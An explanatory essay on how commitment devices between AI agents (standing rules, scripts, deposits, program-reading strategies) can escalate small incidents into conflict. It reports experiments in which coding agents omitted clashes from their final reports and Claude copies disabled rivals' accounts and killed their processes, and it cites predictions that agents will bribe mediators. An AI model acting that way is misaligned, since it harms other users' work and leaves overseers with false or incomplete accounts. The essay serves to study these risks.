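# Commitment devices between AI agents and the escalation of small incidents into conflict

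## What are conditional commitments, and how could they enlarge an incident?

A commitment device is anything that prevents an agent from later departing from a course it has announced or adopted, or leaves it worse off for doing so. People and states have used contracts, hostages and defence treaties in this way. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) can have commitment devices too, often as a standing rule that the agent cannot easily set aside. Such rules can deter attacks and hold agreements together, but an accident can also trigger them.

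Suppose two companies rent space on the same server. One company's agent runs a billing database and the other's runs a search index. Both agents have a standing instruction to block any party that disrupts their service. One night a log file belonging to neither company fills the disk, and both services stall. Each agent looks for a cause, sees the other's process writing heavily, and blocks the other company. A fault that would have caused a few minutes of downtime has now cut both companies off until a human intervenes. Each agent's suspicion was wrong at first, but each has now disrupted the other, so any further retaliation will rest on accurate evidence.

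The example is invented, but experiments from 2026 come fairly close to it. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that needed something another running task already held, such as disk space or a network port. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other task failed. In 31.9% of those cases, the agent's final report mentioned neither the clash nor what the agent had done about it, leaving the failed task's owner to guess the cause. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a longer conflict among three copies of one Claude model. Each copy had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew of the others. They soon took the interference for deliberate sabotage, disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes. With Claude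 Mythos 5, 98% of runs reached a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Neither experiment gave the agents a retaliation rule beforehand. The results are evidence that agents collide and misread collisions, but they don't show what effect a binding rule would add.

### The vocabulary

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that going back would be impossible or would bring significant losses. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A *conditional commitment* has the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Its *trigger* is X as the agent perceives it, so it can fire when X hasn't happened. On the server, both agents' triggers fired although neither had disrupted the other.

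The full disk was an *incident*, a small harmful or hostile-looking event, whether an accident, an error or a minor provocation. Blaming the neighbour for it was *misattribution*, which means either blaming the wrong party or mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. *Escalation* is a rise in the severity of hostile acts or in the number of parties taking them. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pictured rising severity as a ladder of 44 rungs, which *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) adapts for simulated crises between language models. A *cascade* is escalation in which one agent's response triggers another agent's commitment, and so on.

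### Why an agent would bind itself

Giving up options can be an advantage in bargaining, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. This fails if the seller cannot see the bet, or can find the third party and pay for a release. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea at work throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

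Some threats only report what the speaker would do anyway, such as fight back if attacked. Others promise an act that the speaker would not want to carry out when the time came. For example, a service that blocks a neighbour may also hurt itself if the two exchange traffic, and a neighbour that knows this may not believe the threat. The service can make the threat believable by committing in advance to block the neighbour if it misbehaves. Schelling wrote that "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". If the neighbour believes the threat and behaves, no blocking takes place, so the more certain the punishment is, the less often it should happen.

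Schelling (1980) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a successful promise burdens the party that made it, whereas a threat does so when it fails. Threats therefore look like a very small burden to whoever is writing the rule, because they have to be carried out only if something goes wrong.

### Two games

Two small games show how commitments can help or harm agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, for example by keeping to its share of the disk or taking more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs temptation, reward, punishment and sucker; their usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

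| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, it gets 5 instead of 3, and if the other defects, it gets 1 instead of 0. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

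The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. It is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the two lowest payoffs swapped.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Drive straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. There are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each goes straight two times in three, they crash in four games out of nine, and each gets an average payoff of about 1.7.

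Commitment can help both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma but harm both in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can visibly bind itself to "I cooperate if you do, and otherwise I defect." The other agent then gets 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and both are better off. Research on program equilibrium examines when agents that read each other's code can achieve this. In Chicken, the useful commitment is unconditional. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel gets 5 instead of a gamble worth 1.7, but leaves the other driver worse off. If both throw away the wheel, they get 0. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either driver would do better by swerving, but neither is able to.

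Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome between parties with partly opposed aims where someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. Mutual defection and the crash both qualify. Defectors are following their incentives, but two committed drivers crash because their commitments keep them from swerving, even though each has an incentive to swerve.

### Four routes from an incident to a conflict

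A conditional commitment can be triggered by mistake, and the features that make a threat believable also make such mistakes more likely. Schelling points out that a threat with room for discretion is weak, because once it has failed to deter, both sides would rather forget it. The threat therefore has to be tied to something visible, such as carrying a weapon rather than using one, or suspicious behaviour rather than an observed offence. An agent that promises to block "whoever disrupts me" must in practice act on whatever evidence is in its logs. Human review would catch some mistakes, but Hammond and colleagues observe that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Even where humans nominally have a veto, it may not help much. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard, after operators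 who had a minute to override the system trusted it instead.

Schelling compares the problem to a watchdog that bites people who are not trespassing, and puts it into algebra. Say that compliance with a threat is worth 1 to the threatener and 0 to the other side, and that unpunished defiance is worth 0 and 1. Punishment costs the threatener *Y* and the other side *X*. The threatener punishes defiance with probability π, and by mistake punishes a compliant party with probability απ, where α measures how error-prone the mechanism is. Defiance stops paying when (1 − π) − πX falls below zero. The threat is worth making when (1 − απ) − απY stays above zero. Together these give

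1/(1 + X) < π < 1/(α(1 + Y)).

If X = Y = 9 and α = 0.2, a threat to punish with certainty deters, but it also punishes an innocent party one time in five. The threatener ends up with −1 on average, worse than the 0 it would get with no threat. A threat to punish with probability 0.11 deters just as well under these assumptions and gives the threatener an average of 0.78. A hard-coded rule normally punishes with certainty (π = 1), which is the worst setting in this model for a threatener whose sensors make mistakes.

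Two commitments can also be impossible to honour together. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter and treat certain oaths as unbreakable. The buyer of a house swears to pay no more than $16,000. Before that letter arrives, the seller swears to take no less than $19,000. Many prices would have suited both, but the sale fails because neither knew in time what the other had sworn, even though neither was mistaken about the house. Both now want a way out, but each way out favours one of them, so they may fail to agree on that as well. On the server, two agents are in the same position if each has guaranteed its customers the last free block of disk space. If every party sees an advantage in swearing first, they enter a commitment race.

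How far an incident escalates also depends on the size of each response. An agent's response gain is the harm it returns divided by the harm it perceives. If two agents answer each other with a gain of 1.2, the tenth reply is about six times as severe as the original incident. With a gain of 0.8, it is about a tenth as severe, and the exchange dies out. Deterrence gives agents a reason to choose a gain above one. Schelling writes that, as far as the power to deter goes, no threat is too large if the other side believes it, because nobody has to carry out a threat large enough to succeed. But a disproportionate threat does harm once a false alarm triggers it. Even a gain of exactly one can prolong a conflict, since tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, can keep two agents retaliating in turn after a single error.

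Agents may also come to overreact even if nobody writes a rule telling them to. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describe a hypothetical case in which two states' offensive and defensive cyber agents learn that they reach their goals faster by being aggressive, until the two sides are exchanging attacks with real-world effects. The nearest recorded event is probably the 2010 flash crash, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

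Finally, a response can trigger the commitments of third parties. Suppose a third company's agent has agreed to block anyone the billing agent blocks. If the billing agent blocks the search index, the third agent does too, even though it has no dispute with the index and no information about the disk. States make such pledges deliberately. Schelling interprets defence treaties between strong and weak nations as a way for the strong nation to get rid of "an embarrassing freedom of choice". Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network and do far more damage, but the cases they present alongside this warning each involve a single automated weapon system. They give no example of such a cascade in a network of AI agents.

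### What "no one intended" means

A conflict is unintended if every party would have rejected the outcome had they foreseen it, even if their individual acts were deliberate. Both agents on the server blocked each other on purpose, following their owners' instructions exactly. The conflict was still unintended, because neither owner would have accepted a night without service over a full log file.

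A deliberate threat carried out as planned does not produce a conflict that neither side wanted. If the search company had attacked the billing database, knowing about the rule and judging the attack worth a block, it would have chosen a result that the other side had announced in advance. The same device can produce either kind of conflict. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. A launch after a real attack would have carried out the threat as designed, but a launch after a false alarm would have started a war that neither side wanted.

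Schelling describes a kind of threat that falls between the two, the threat that leaves something to chance. A state deliberately lets a crisis become dangerous so that the other side will back down for fear of an accident. It might prefer threatening a one-in-twenty risk of general war to threatening certain war, because if the other side doesn't back down, it still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. If war follows, it passes the test because nobody wanted it, even though one state wanted the risk. An owner who gives an agent a hair-trigger rule to frighten competitors is making the same bet.

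### Where the problem sits among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of interacting AI systems into miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents that do not, and collusion where people wanted competition. They list seven risk factors under these three failure modes. Three bear directly on commitments that go wrong: commitment and trust, destabilising dynamics (agents that keep adapting to one another), and network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections can transform the whole group's behaviour. The other four are private information, the pressures of training and competition, goals or abilities that appear only in a group, and security holes created by interaction between agents. Mistaken and incompatible commitments both come under commitment and trust, in an entry on rigidity. Over-retaliation is closest to the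 feedback loops discussed under destabilising dynamics, and the spread to third parties also involves network effects. An unintended conflict of the kind on the server therefore needs several of these factors at once, which is one reason tests of a single agent are unlikely to reveal it.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, most of these dynamics had not yet emerged when the taxonomy appeared in February 2025. That is less true now, since Anthropic modelled its turf-war experiment on behaviour it had already seen in real deployments.

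The taxonomy treats commitment as dual-use, and a missing commitment can be as dangerous as a rigid one. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's growing power contributed heavily to the First World War. On that account, Germany would have had less reason to fight if Russia could have credibly committed not to expand its influence.

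## How can an AI agent bind itself?

An AI agent can bind itself by putting money or a program where neither it nor its owner can easily reach. A promise made in conversation is not enough, because having written it does not constrain what a language model writes next. The model may not remember the promise in its next session, and its owner can replace it with another model overnight. Schelling's house buyer similarly made a bet that someone else would enforce, rather than relying on his word.

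A commitment device binds most firmly when others can verify the commitment, its maker cannot revoke it, and it executes when the trigger occurs without anyone having to decide. Such a commitment is the most believable, but also the hardest to stop after a false alarm.

| Device | Can others verify it? | Can its maker revoke it? | Does it execute without a further decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in conversation | Only that the agent made it | Yes | No |
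| Standing instruction in a prompt | Rarely | Yes, by editing the prompt | No, the model has to apply it |
| Background script | Rarely | Yes, by deleting it | Yes |
| Published code | Only if they can tell it is the code running | Usually, with an update | Yes, unless it consults a model |
| Money in escrow | Yes, by asking the holder | Only if the holder agrees | No, the holder decides |
| Smart contract | Yes | Only if the code allows it | Yes, once it has its inputs |
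| Delegation to a mediator | As far as they trust the mediator | Depends on the terms | No, the mediator decides |
| Attested hardware | As far as they trust the chip's manufacturer | Yes, by switching it off | Yes, while it runs |

The maker of a commitment may be the agent or its owner, and a device can bind one without binding the other. An agent usually can't edit its own standing instructions, but its owner can do so in seconds. Another company's agent has to consider what both might do, so an instruction that binds only the agent gives little assurance.

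### Promises, instructions and scripts

An agent can have a reason to keep a promise if others will remember who broke it, but this requires an identity the agent cannot easily shed. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, point out that bots are more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one party operates under many identities. An agent with a bad reputation can return under a new identity. Reputation therefore probably restrains a well-known company more than it restrains the company's agents.

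A prompt instruction such as "block any party that disrupts our service" is less firm than it looks, because the model has to judge what counts as disruption and may judge differently from one run to the next. Outsiders can't normally read the prompt. Even if the owner shows them a copy, they can't tell whether the agent is using it.

A background script follows a fixed rule without further judgement from the model that wrote it. It might check the disk every minute and block whichever process is writing most, and it can keep doing so long after the model has finished its task. The Claude agents in Anthropic's turf-war experiment wrote scripts of this sort to kill rival processes. A rival can see its processes dying without knowing what rule it has broken. Like a public threat, a hidden script can be triggered by an accident, but it deters nobody because nobody has been warned.

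### Published code, attested hardware and mediators

Publishing the code solves the problem of the hidden rule, provided others can check that the published version is the one running. One way to check is to use attested hardware, in which the processor signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded, using a key the manufacturer built in. Others then have to trust the manufacturer instead of the agent's owner. If the program is a language model, though, others can know exactly which model is running and still not know how it will respond to an incident.

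A cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly can replace trust in the chip, but producing it adds computing time. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported running times 10 to 20 times the normal for networks no larger than GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Neither method guarantees that the program receives true information. Sun and colleagues imagine two cars that read each other's programs before crossing an intersection. Both programs follow a shared signal, under which one car sometimes proceeds with caution while the other stops. A car that misreads "caution" as "fast" does better, and its owner may be able to cause the misreading without changing the code the other car inspected.

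The mediator that issues the signal can be corrupt. In the same game, a driver who obeys a fair mediator gets 4.3 on average. A driver who bribes the mediator to favour it every time gets 7, so it gains from any bribe smaller than about 2.7 per game. The other driver cannot prove the bribery, because a fair random signal could also have produced a run of bad luck.

### A deposit and a data feed

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the contract, and its author can't alter or stop it unless the code provides a way. But the contract can read only data on the ledger, so a contract about events elsewhere needs a data feed to report them.

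Suppose the search company on the shared server could gain $1,000 by crowding the other company's billing database off the disk, and wants to show that it won't. Its agent pays a deposit into a smart contract. If a monitoring service reports that the agent has attacked the database, the contract keeps the deposit. Otherwise it returns the money after a month. If the monitoring service's reports are always accurate, any deposit above $1,000 makes the attack unprofitable. Sun and colleagues give the same rule for their intersection, where a driver who would gain 1 by disobeying the signal must stand to lose more than 1.

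Real feeds miss attacks and report false ones. Call the deposit *D* and the gain from attacking *G*. Let *d* be the chance that the feed reports a real attack, and *f* the chance that it reports one in a month without any. Attacking is then worth *G* − *dD* on average, and keeping the promise is worth −*fD*. The promise holds if

*D* > *G*/(*d* − *f*).

If the feed catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet months, the deposit has to exceed $1,136. An agent that deposits $1,200 and keeps its promise will still lose the money about one month in fifty, an average cost of $24 a month. If false alarms rise to 30% of quiet months, the deposit has to exceed $1,667, and keeping the promise costs at least $500 a month on average. With a less accurate feed, the agent therefore has to deposit more and will lose the deposit more often even when it keeps its promise.

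Now the log file fills the disk. The monitoring service detects the search agent's heavy writing and reports an attack, and the contract takes the $1,200. An hour later both companies may agree that the log was to blame, but the contract has no appeal step. The search agent also has nothing left at stake, so an attack would again be worth the full $1,000 until it pays a new deposit. The ledger also holds a public record of an attack that never happened. If the billing agent has a rule to block anyone who forfeits a deposit, the error will also cause it to block the search agent.

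If the forfeited deposit goes to the billing company, it compensates the company for real attacks but also gives it a reason to fake one, or to bribe the monitoring service with up to $1,200. Destroying the deposit instead removes both the compensation and the motive to cheat.

A similar contract could back a threat. The billing agent might deposit money that it will lose unless it blocks whomever the feed names. After a false report, it would have to lose the deposit or block a neighbour it may know to be innocent. A deposit that backs a promise not to attack is safer, because a mistake costs one party a fixed sum and doesn't require anyone to attack.

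*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for paying agents through smart contracts, has the same problem with faulty reports. A client locks up payment, a provider submits work, and only an evaluator can mark the job complete. In the public discussion of the standard, one developer objected that a mistaken evaluator leaves the parties with no remedy, because a rejection is final, and proposed letting two out of three reviewers settle disputes. Another contributor wanted evaluators to put up their own money, noting that this works only if they would lose more than they could gain from corruption. The evaluator then needs a deposit for the same reason the agent does, and someone has to judge the evaluator.

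### How traders have exploited binding commitments

Commitment devices have already been tested on blockchains, where people can gain a great deal by breaking them. Sun and colleagues, two of whom worked at the blockchain research company Flashbots, describe what happened when traders delegated their decisions to programs. A trader's order is a commitment to trade on stated terms, and it becomes binding when a block producer adds it to the ledger. The block producer sees the order before it becomes binding and chooses what goes before and after it. If the order is to buy a token, the block producer can buy the token first, let the trader's purchase push up the price, and then sell. The trader's program carries out the order as stated, but the trader loses money because the block producer could read the order and act before it took effect.

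Penalties don't always prevent such behaviour. Most of the systems that Sun and colleagues surveyed in 2023 relied on catching cheats and fining them, because proving good conduct in advance was slow and complicated. A fine fails when a single act of cheating can earn far more than the fine. They cite an April 2023 incident in which someone exploited such a mismatch, causing losses of $20 million.

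These losses are documented. Sun and colleagues also predict that AI agents will bribe mediators, misreport their own settings, and jam communications so that a mediator never receives a rival's commitment. They base these predictions on incentives and on experiments with simpler learning programs, and give no examples from deployed AI agents.

The trading cases suggest another danger for agents that publish threats. A third party that can read the exact trigger knows which false report would make one agent carry out its threat against another. Sun and colleagues do not describe such an attack, but it would require only the ability to read a commitment and act first, as in the trading cases. A vaguer trigger would be harder to exploit this way, but also harder for others to verify.

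### Does automation make a threat more believable?

The usual argument for automating a threat is that a machine won't hesitate, because it doesn't weigh whether retaliation is still worthwhile unless it is programmed to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more convincing, using two surveys of the British public and one of members of Parliament. Each survey described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin controls the launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO attack. The table shows how answers to the automated version differed.

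| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Willingness to attack anyway | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

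The survey wording explains some of the difference between the public samples. The 2023 survey stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence in 2024, and the effect on willingness to attack was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. Automation is supposed to make people back down by making them expect the threat to be carried out. Yet *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% on average with automation and 38.5% without. The MPs were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated, even though they thought a launch was only slightly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would be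 easier to use as an excuse to voters. The survey included only 117 MPs, too few to show which explanation is right.

Respondents in all three surveys also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would have to verify this itself, while the other side had a strong incentive to bluff. The surveys are decent evidence that an automated threat can frighten people who believe it exists, but they don't measure how hard it would be to convince people that it exists, or how one AI agent would respond to another's threat.

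Real systems have seldom been as automatic as the one in the survey. Even Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", left the launch decision to a person. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership.

### What agents used in 2026

The best-documented device for deployed agents in 2026 was the payment mandate, which limits what an agent may buy. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for AP2, a system Google introduced, lets a user approve a purchase in advance and leave the agent to complete it. The user approves the conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and the resulting mandate carries a digital signature. One example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows the agent to buy a single pair of limited-edition shoes from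 a named merchant within an hour. The merchant's software, which uses no language model, checks the purchase against the mandate and must refuse it if the mandate contains a condition the software doesn't recognise.

Mandates are easy to verify. The two specifications don't describe a way to revoke one early, and they advise giving it the shortest lifetime that will let the agent finish its task. But a mandate doesn't carry out a purchase, and the agent remains free to buy nothing. An error in checking a mandate would normally lead to a refused sale or an unwanted purchase. AP2 allows others to define new types of mandate, so someone could write one that authorises retaliation, but the specifications cover only payments. *AP2*, a guide to the protocol by the software company Lumar, rated adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026.

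Payments on blockchains were far more numerous, though it's unclear how many came from agents. The most widely used system, x402, lets software pay for a web service as part of requesting it. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted 198.9 million x402 payments worth about $52.7 million, or roughly 26 cents each, and found that most of the volume did not come from agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn that someone with a stake in the payment count can artificially inflate it. That also makes figures such as the 138 million payments on one blockchain, which Grigera Naón (2026) reported for Fortune in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, less reliable. Even a genuine x402 payment only completes a purchase and doesn't commit the agent to anything afterwards.

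Agents could also register a public identity on a blockchain, which might make their promises somewhat more credible. But under *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, an agent's owner can transfer the agent to someone else or update its registration file. The entry records who controls the agent but doesn't constrain how the agent will behave.

The stronger devices were mostly still proposals. ERC-8183, the scheme for holding an agent's payment until an evaluator approves the work, was a draft. It had no official deployments as of March 2026, according to qntx's developer kit *erc8183*. The trade news site CryptoSlate listed attested hardware among the possible ways to back an evaluator's judgement, but found no settled standard for it. One contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8183* suggested that an agent could lodge a sealed policy on the ledger and reveal it later. That would prove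 the agent hadn't invented the policy after the event, but while sealed, the policy couldn't deter anyone who didn't know what it threatened.

All of these systems are for buying, selling or identification, and none commits an agent to retaliate or to defend an ally.

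## Can agents that read each other's code end up in needless conflict?

Agents that read each other's code can end up in needless conflict, although reading code also makes cooperation possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. An agent that can read the other's program before a Prisoner's Dilemma can choose to cooperate only if that program will cooperate back, which gives the other side a reason to submit a program that does. Two such programs still end up in conflict when they fail to recognise each other, and they can do so even when both reason correctly, if the rule they reason from is badly chosen.

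Tennenholtz (2004) gave the standard model in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then outputs a move. In his example, which resembles the shared server, two programmers in a Prisoner's Dilemma decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player could get more by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

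The model assumes that the program each side reads is the program that runs. Attested hardware is one attempt to guarantee this in practice.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This sustains cooperation in a game played only once, without a court or deposit to enforce it.

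The scheme works only if the two programs are identical. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space is enough to break it. So is writing the same rule in other words, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Each program defects because the other's text doesn't match its own, so both players get 1, even though both wrote programs meant to cooperate.

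This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by copying the other's text exactly. But neither can do so once both are bound to the programs they submitted. Even if they could still change programs, two players who switched to each other's version at the same moment would again have programs that don't match.

Players can avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand on the text of their programs. Two companies that rent the same agent from the same supplier might have matching code without coordinating, but the match would break if one received an update before the other. Agents built independently are unlikely to have matching code.

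### Proving what the other program will do

A program can instead try to prove how the other program will behave, however its code is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built programs that do this. They cooperate without needing identical code and never cooperate with a program that defects. These programs had unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied versions that check every proof up to *k* characters long and then stop.

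Two of their programs differ mainly in what they do when the search finds nothing:

- The strict program, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.
- The lenient program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect.

Whether the lenient program cooperates can depend on its proof-length limit *k*. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates if *k* is ten characters, because no proof of defection is that short. If *k* is a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

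The strict program can't end up cooperating with a defector. An owner worried about harming innocent neighbours would probably choose the lenient program, because it can't end up defecting against a cooperator. Both guarantees assume that the proof system never proves anything false.

It is harder to see what either program does against its own copy. Two copies of the strict program cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it proves that the other will. This requirement looks like a regress that no finite proof could complete. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both would defect.

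The strict program cooperates with its copy because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let C be the statement "the strict program cooperates with its copy". The program cooperates if it finds a proof of C, so anyone who reads the code can prove that *if C is provable, then C is true*. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this conditional statement can also prove C. So a proof of C exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

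It may seem odd that a proof of "if C is provable, then C is true" should be enough to give C. One might expect a proof system to be able to prove such a conditional about any statement at all, but it can't, because it can't prove that its own proofs are always reliable. Here the program's code makes up for this by turning a proof of C into an act of cooperation. The theorem's own proof then avoids the regress with a sentence that refers to itself:

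1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then C is true". A standard theorem guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable. Putting this together with S gives a proof of C. So if S is provable, C is provable.
3. The program's code ensures that if C is provable, C is true. So if S is provable, C is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is exactly what S means. The first three steps have therefore proved S.
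5. Since S is provable, step 3 gives C, and the whole argument is a proof of C.

For programs with a search limit, Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that tracks proof lengths. It shows that the proof fits within *k* characters once *k* is large enough.

The same argument also works for defection, because it doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Let D be the statement "the lenient program defects against its copy". The lenient program defects if it finds a proof of D, so its code guarantees that if D is provable, D is true. Löb's theorem then shows that D is provable. Both copies find the proof and defect. They get 1 each, although both would have cooperated if they had found no proof.

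Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that the rule "share if and only if they would share with me" is consistent with both sides sharing and with both taking. When the agents are proof-based programs, whichever outcome they search for a proof of, cooperation or defection, becomes self-fulfilling.

Two lenient programs defect against each other without misjudging each other, unlike the server agents in the opening example, which each blamed the wrong party. Each program correctly predicts that the other will defect, but the prediction is true only because both make it. More computing power makes the problem worse. Two lenient programs with very short search limits cooperate because neither can prove anything, but they start to defect once their limits are long enough. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly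 because they don't understand each other well. They recommend that an institution switch from lenient policies to strict ones before revealing its inner workings.

Even specialists can misjudge these rules. Critch and colleagues also described a program meant to pre-empt exploitation, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that it defects against every program if it searches long enough for a proof. Suppose there is a proof that it will defect. Then "if I cooperate, the other will defect" is also provable, because in logic a conditional is true when its first half is false. The program finds that proof and defects. A proof of its defection would therefore make it defect,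 and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the opponent's code.

### The strict program against the lenient one

In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that the strict program would exploit the lenient one, but couldn't prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code gives the other, which suggests that the two must make opposite moves. But the swap doesn't change the proof checker, which might represent the two actions differently, so one program's search for a proof could succeed while the other's failed.

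In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues settled the question with a proof system in which the swap works throughout. It represents the two actions by two symbols and has an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without fixing which is which. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Swapping the two symbols in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. So when one program searches for a proof and the other searches for its mirror image, both searches succeed or both fail.
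3. The two programs therefore make opposite moves, and exactly one of them cooperates.
4. The strict program never cooperates with a defector, so the lenient program is the one that cooperates.

The result holds for every search limit, as long as both programs have the same one, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean. It also means that neither program finds the proof it is looking for. The lenient program does cooperate and the strict program does defect, but neither can prove this about the other within the limit. Each therefore falls back on its default, which gives the strict program 5 and the lenient program 0. The strict program does better than a program that openly always defects, which gets only 1 against the lenient program because its defection is easy to prove.

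With the usual payoffs and a large *k*, an owner choosing between the two programs faces this game:

| | Other submits strict | Other submits lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Submit strict** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Submit lenient** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

The strict program is better for an owner whatever the other owner does, and if both choose it, both get 3. Self-interest therefore leads owners choosing between these two programs to cooperate. Mutual defection happens only if both owners choose the lenient program, perhaps because it sounds more peaceful.

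### Simulating the other program

It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an agent built on a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Running the other agent's program to see what it does is much easier, but if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability, each program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but eventually one program cooperates immediately. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so the original program cooperates too. If the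 probability is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

The probability has to be small because a defector can exploit it. At 5%, a program that always defects gets a payoff of 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2, while cooperating would have earned it 3. With these payoffs, cooperation remains the best reply as long as the probability is no more than a third.

With three players, the number of simulations can grow without end, because each program has two others to simulate and each of those may simulate two more. A program could pick one opponent at random instead, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game where this causes misattribution. The first player is supposed to punish whichever of the other two defects. It simulates the second player and sees it defect, but can't tell whether that player defected first or was punishing the third player for defecting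 when the second simulated it. The first player therefore doesn't know which of them to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that the simulations stop together and each program can see who defected first.

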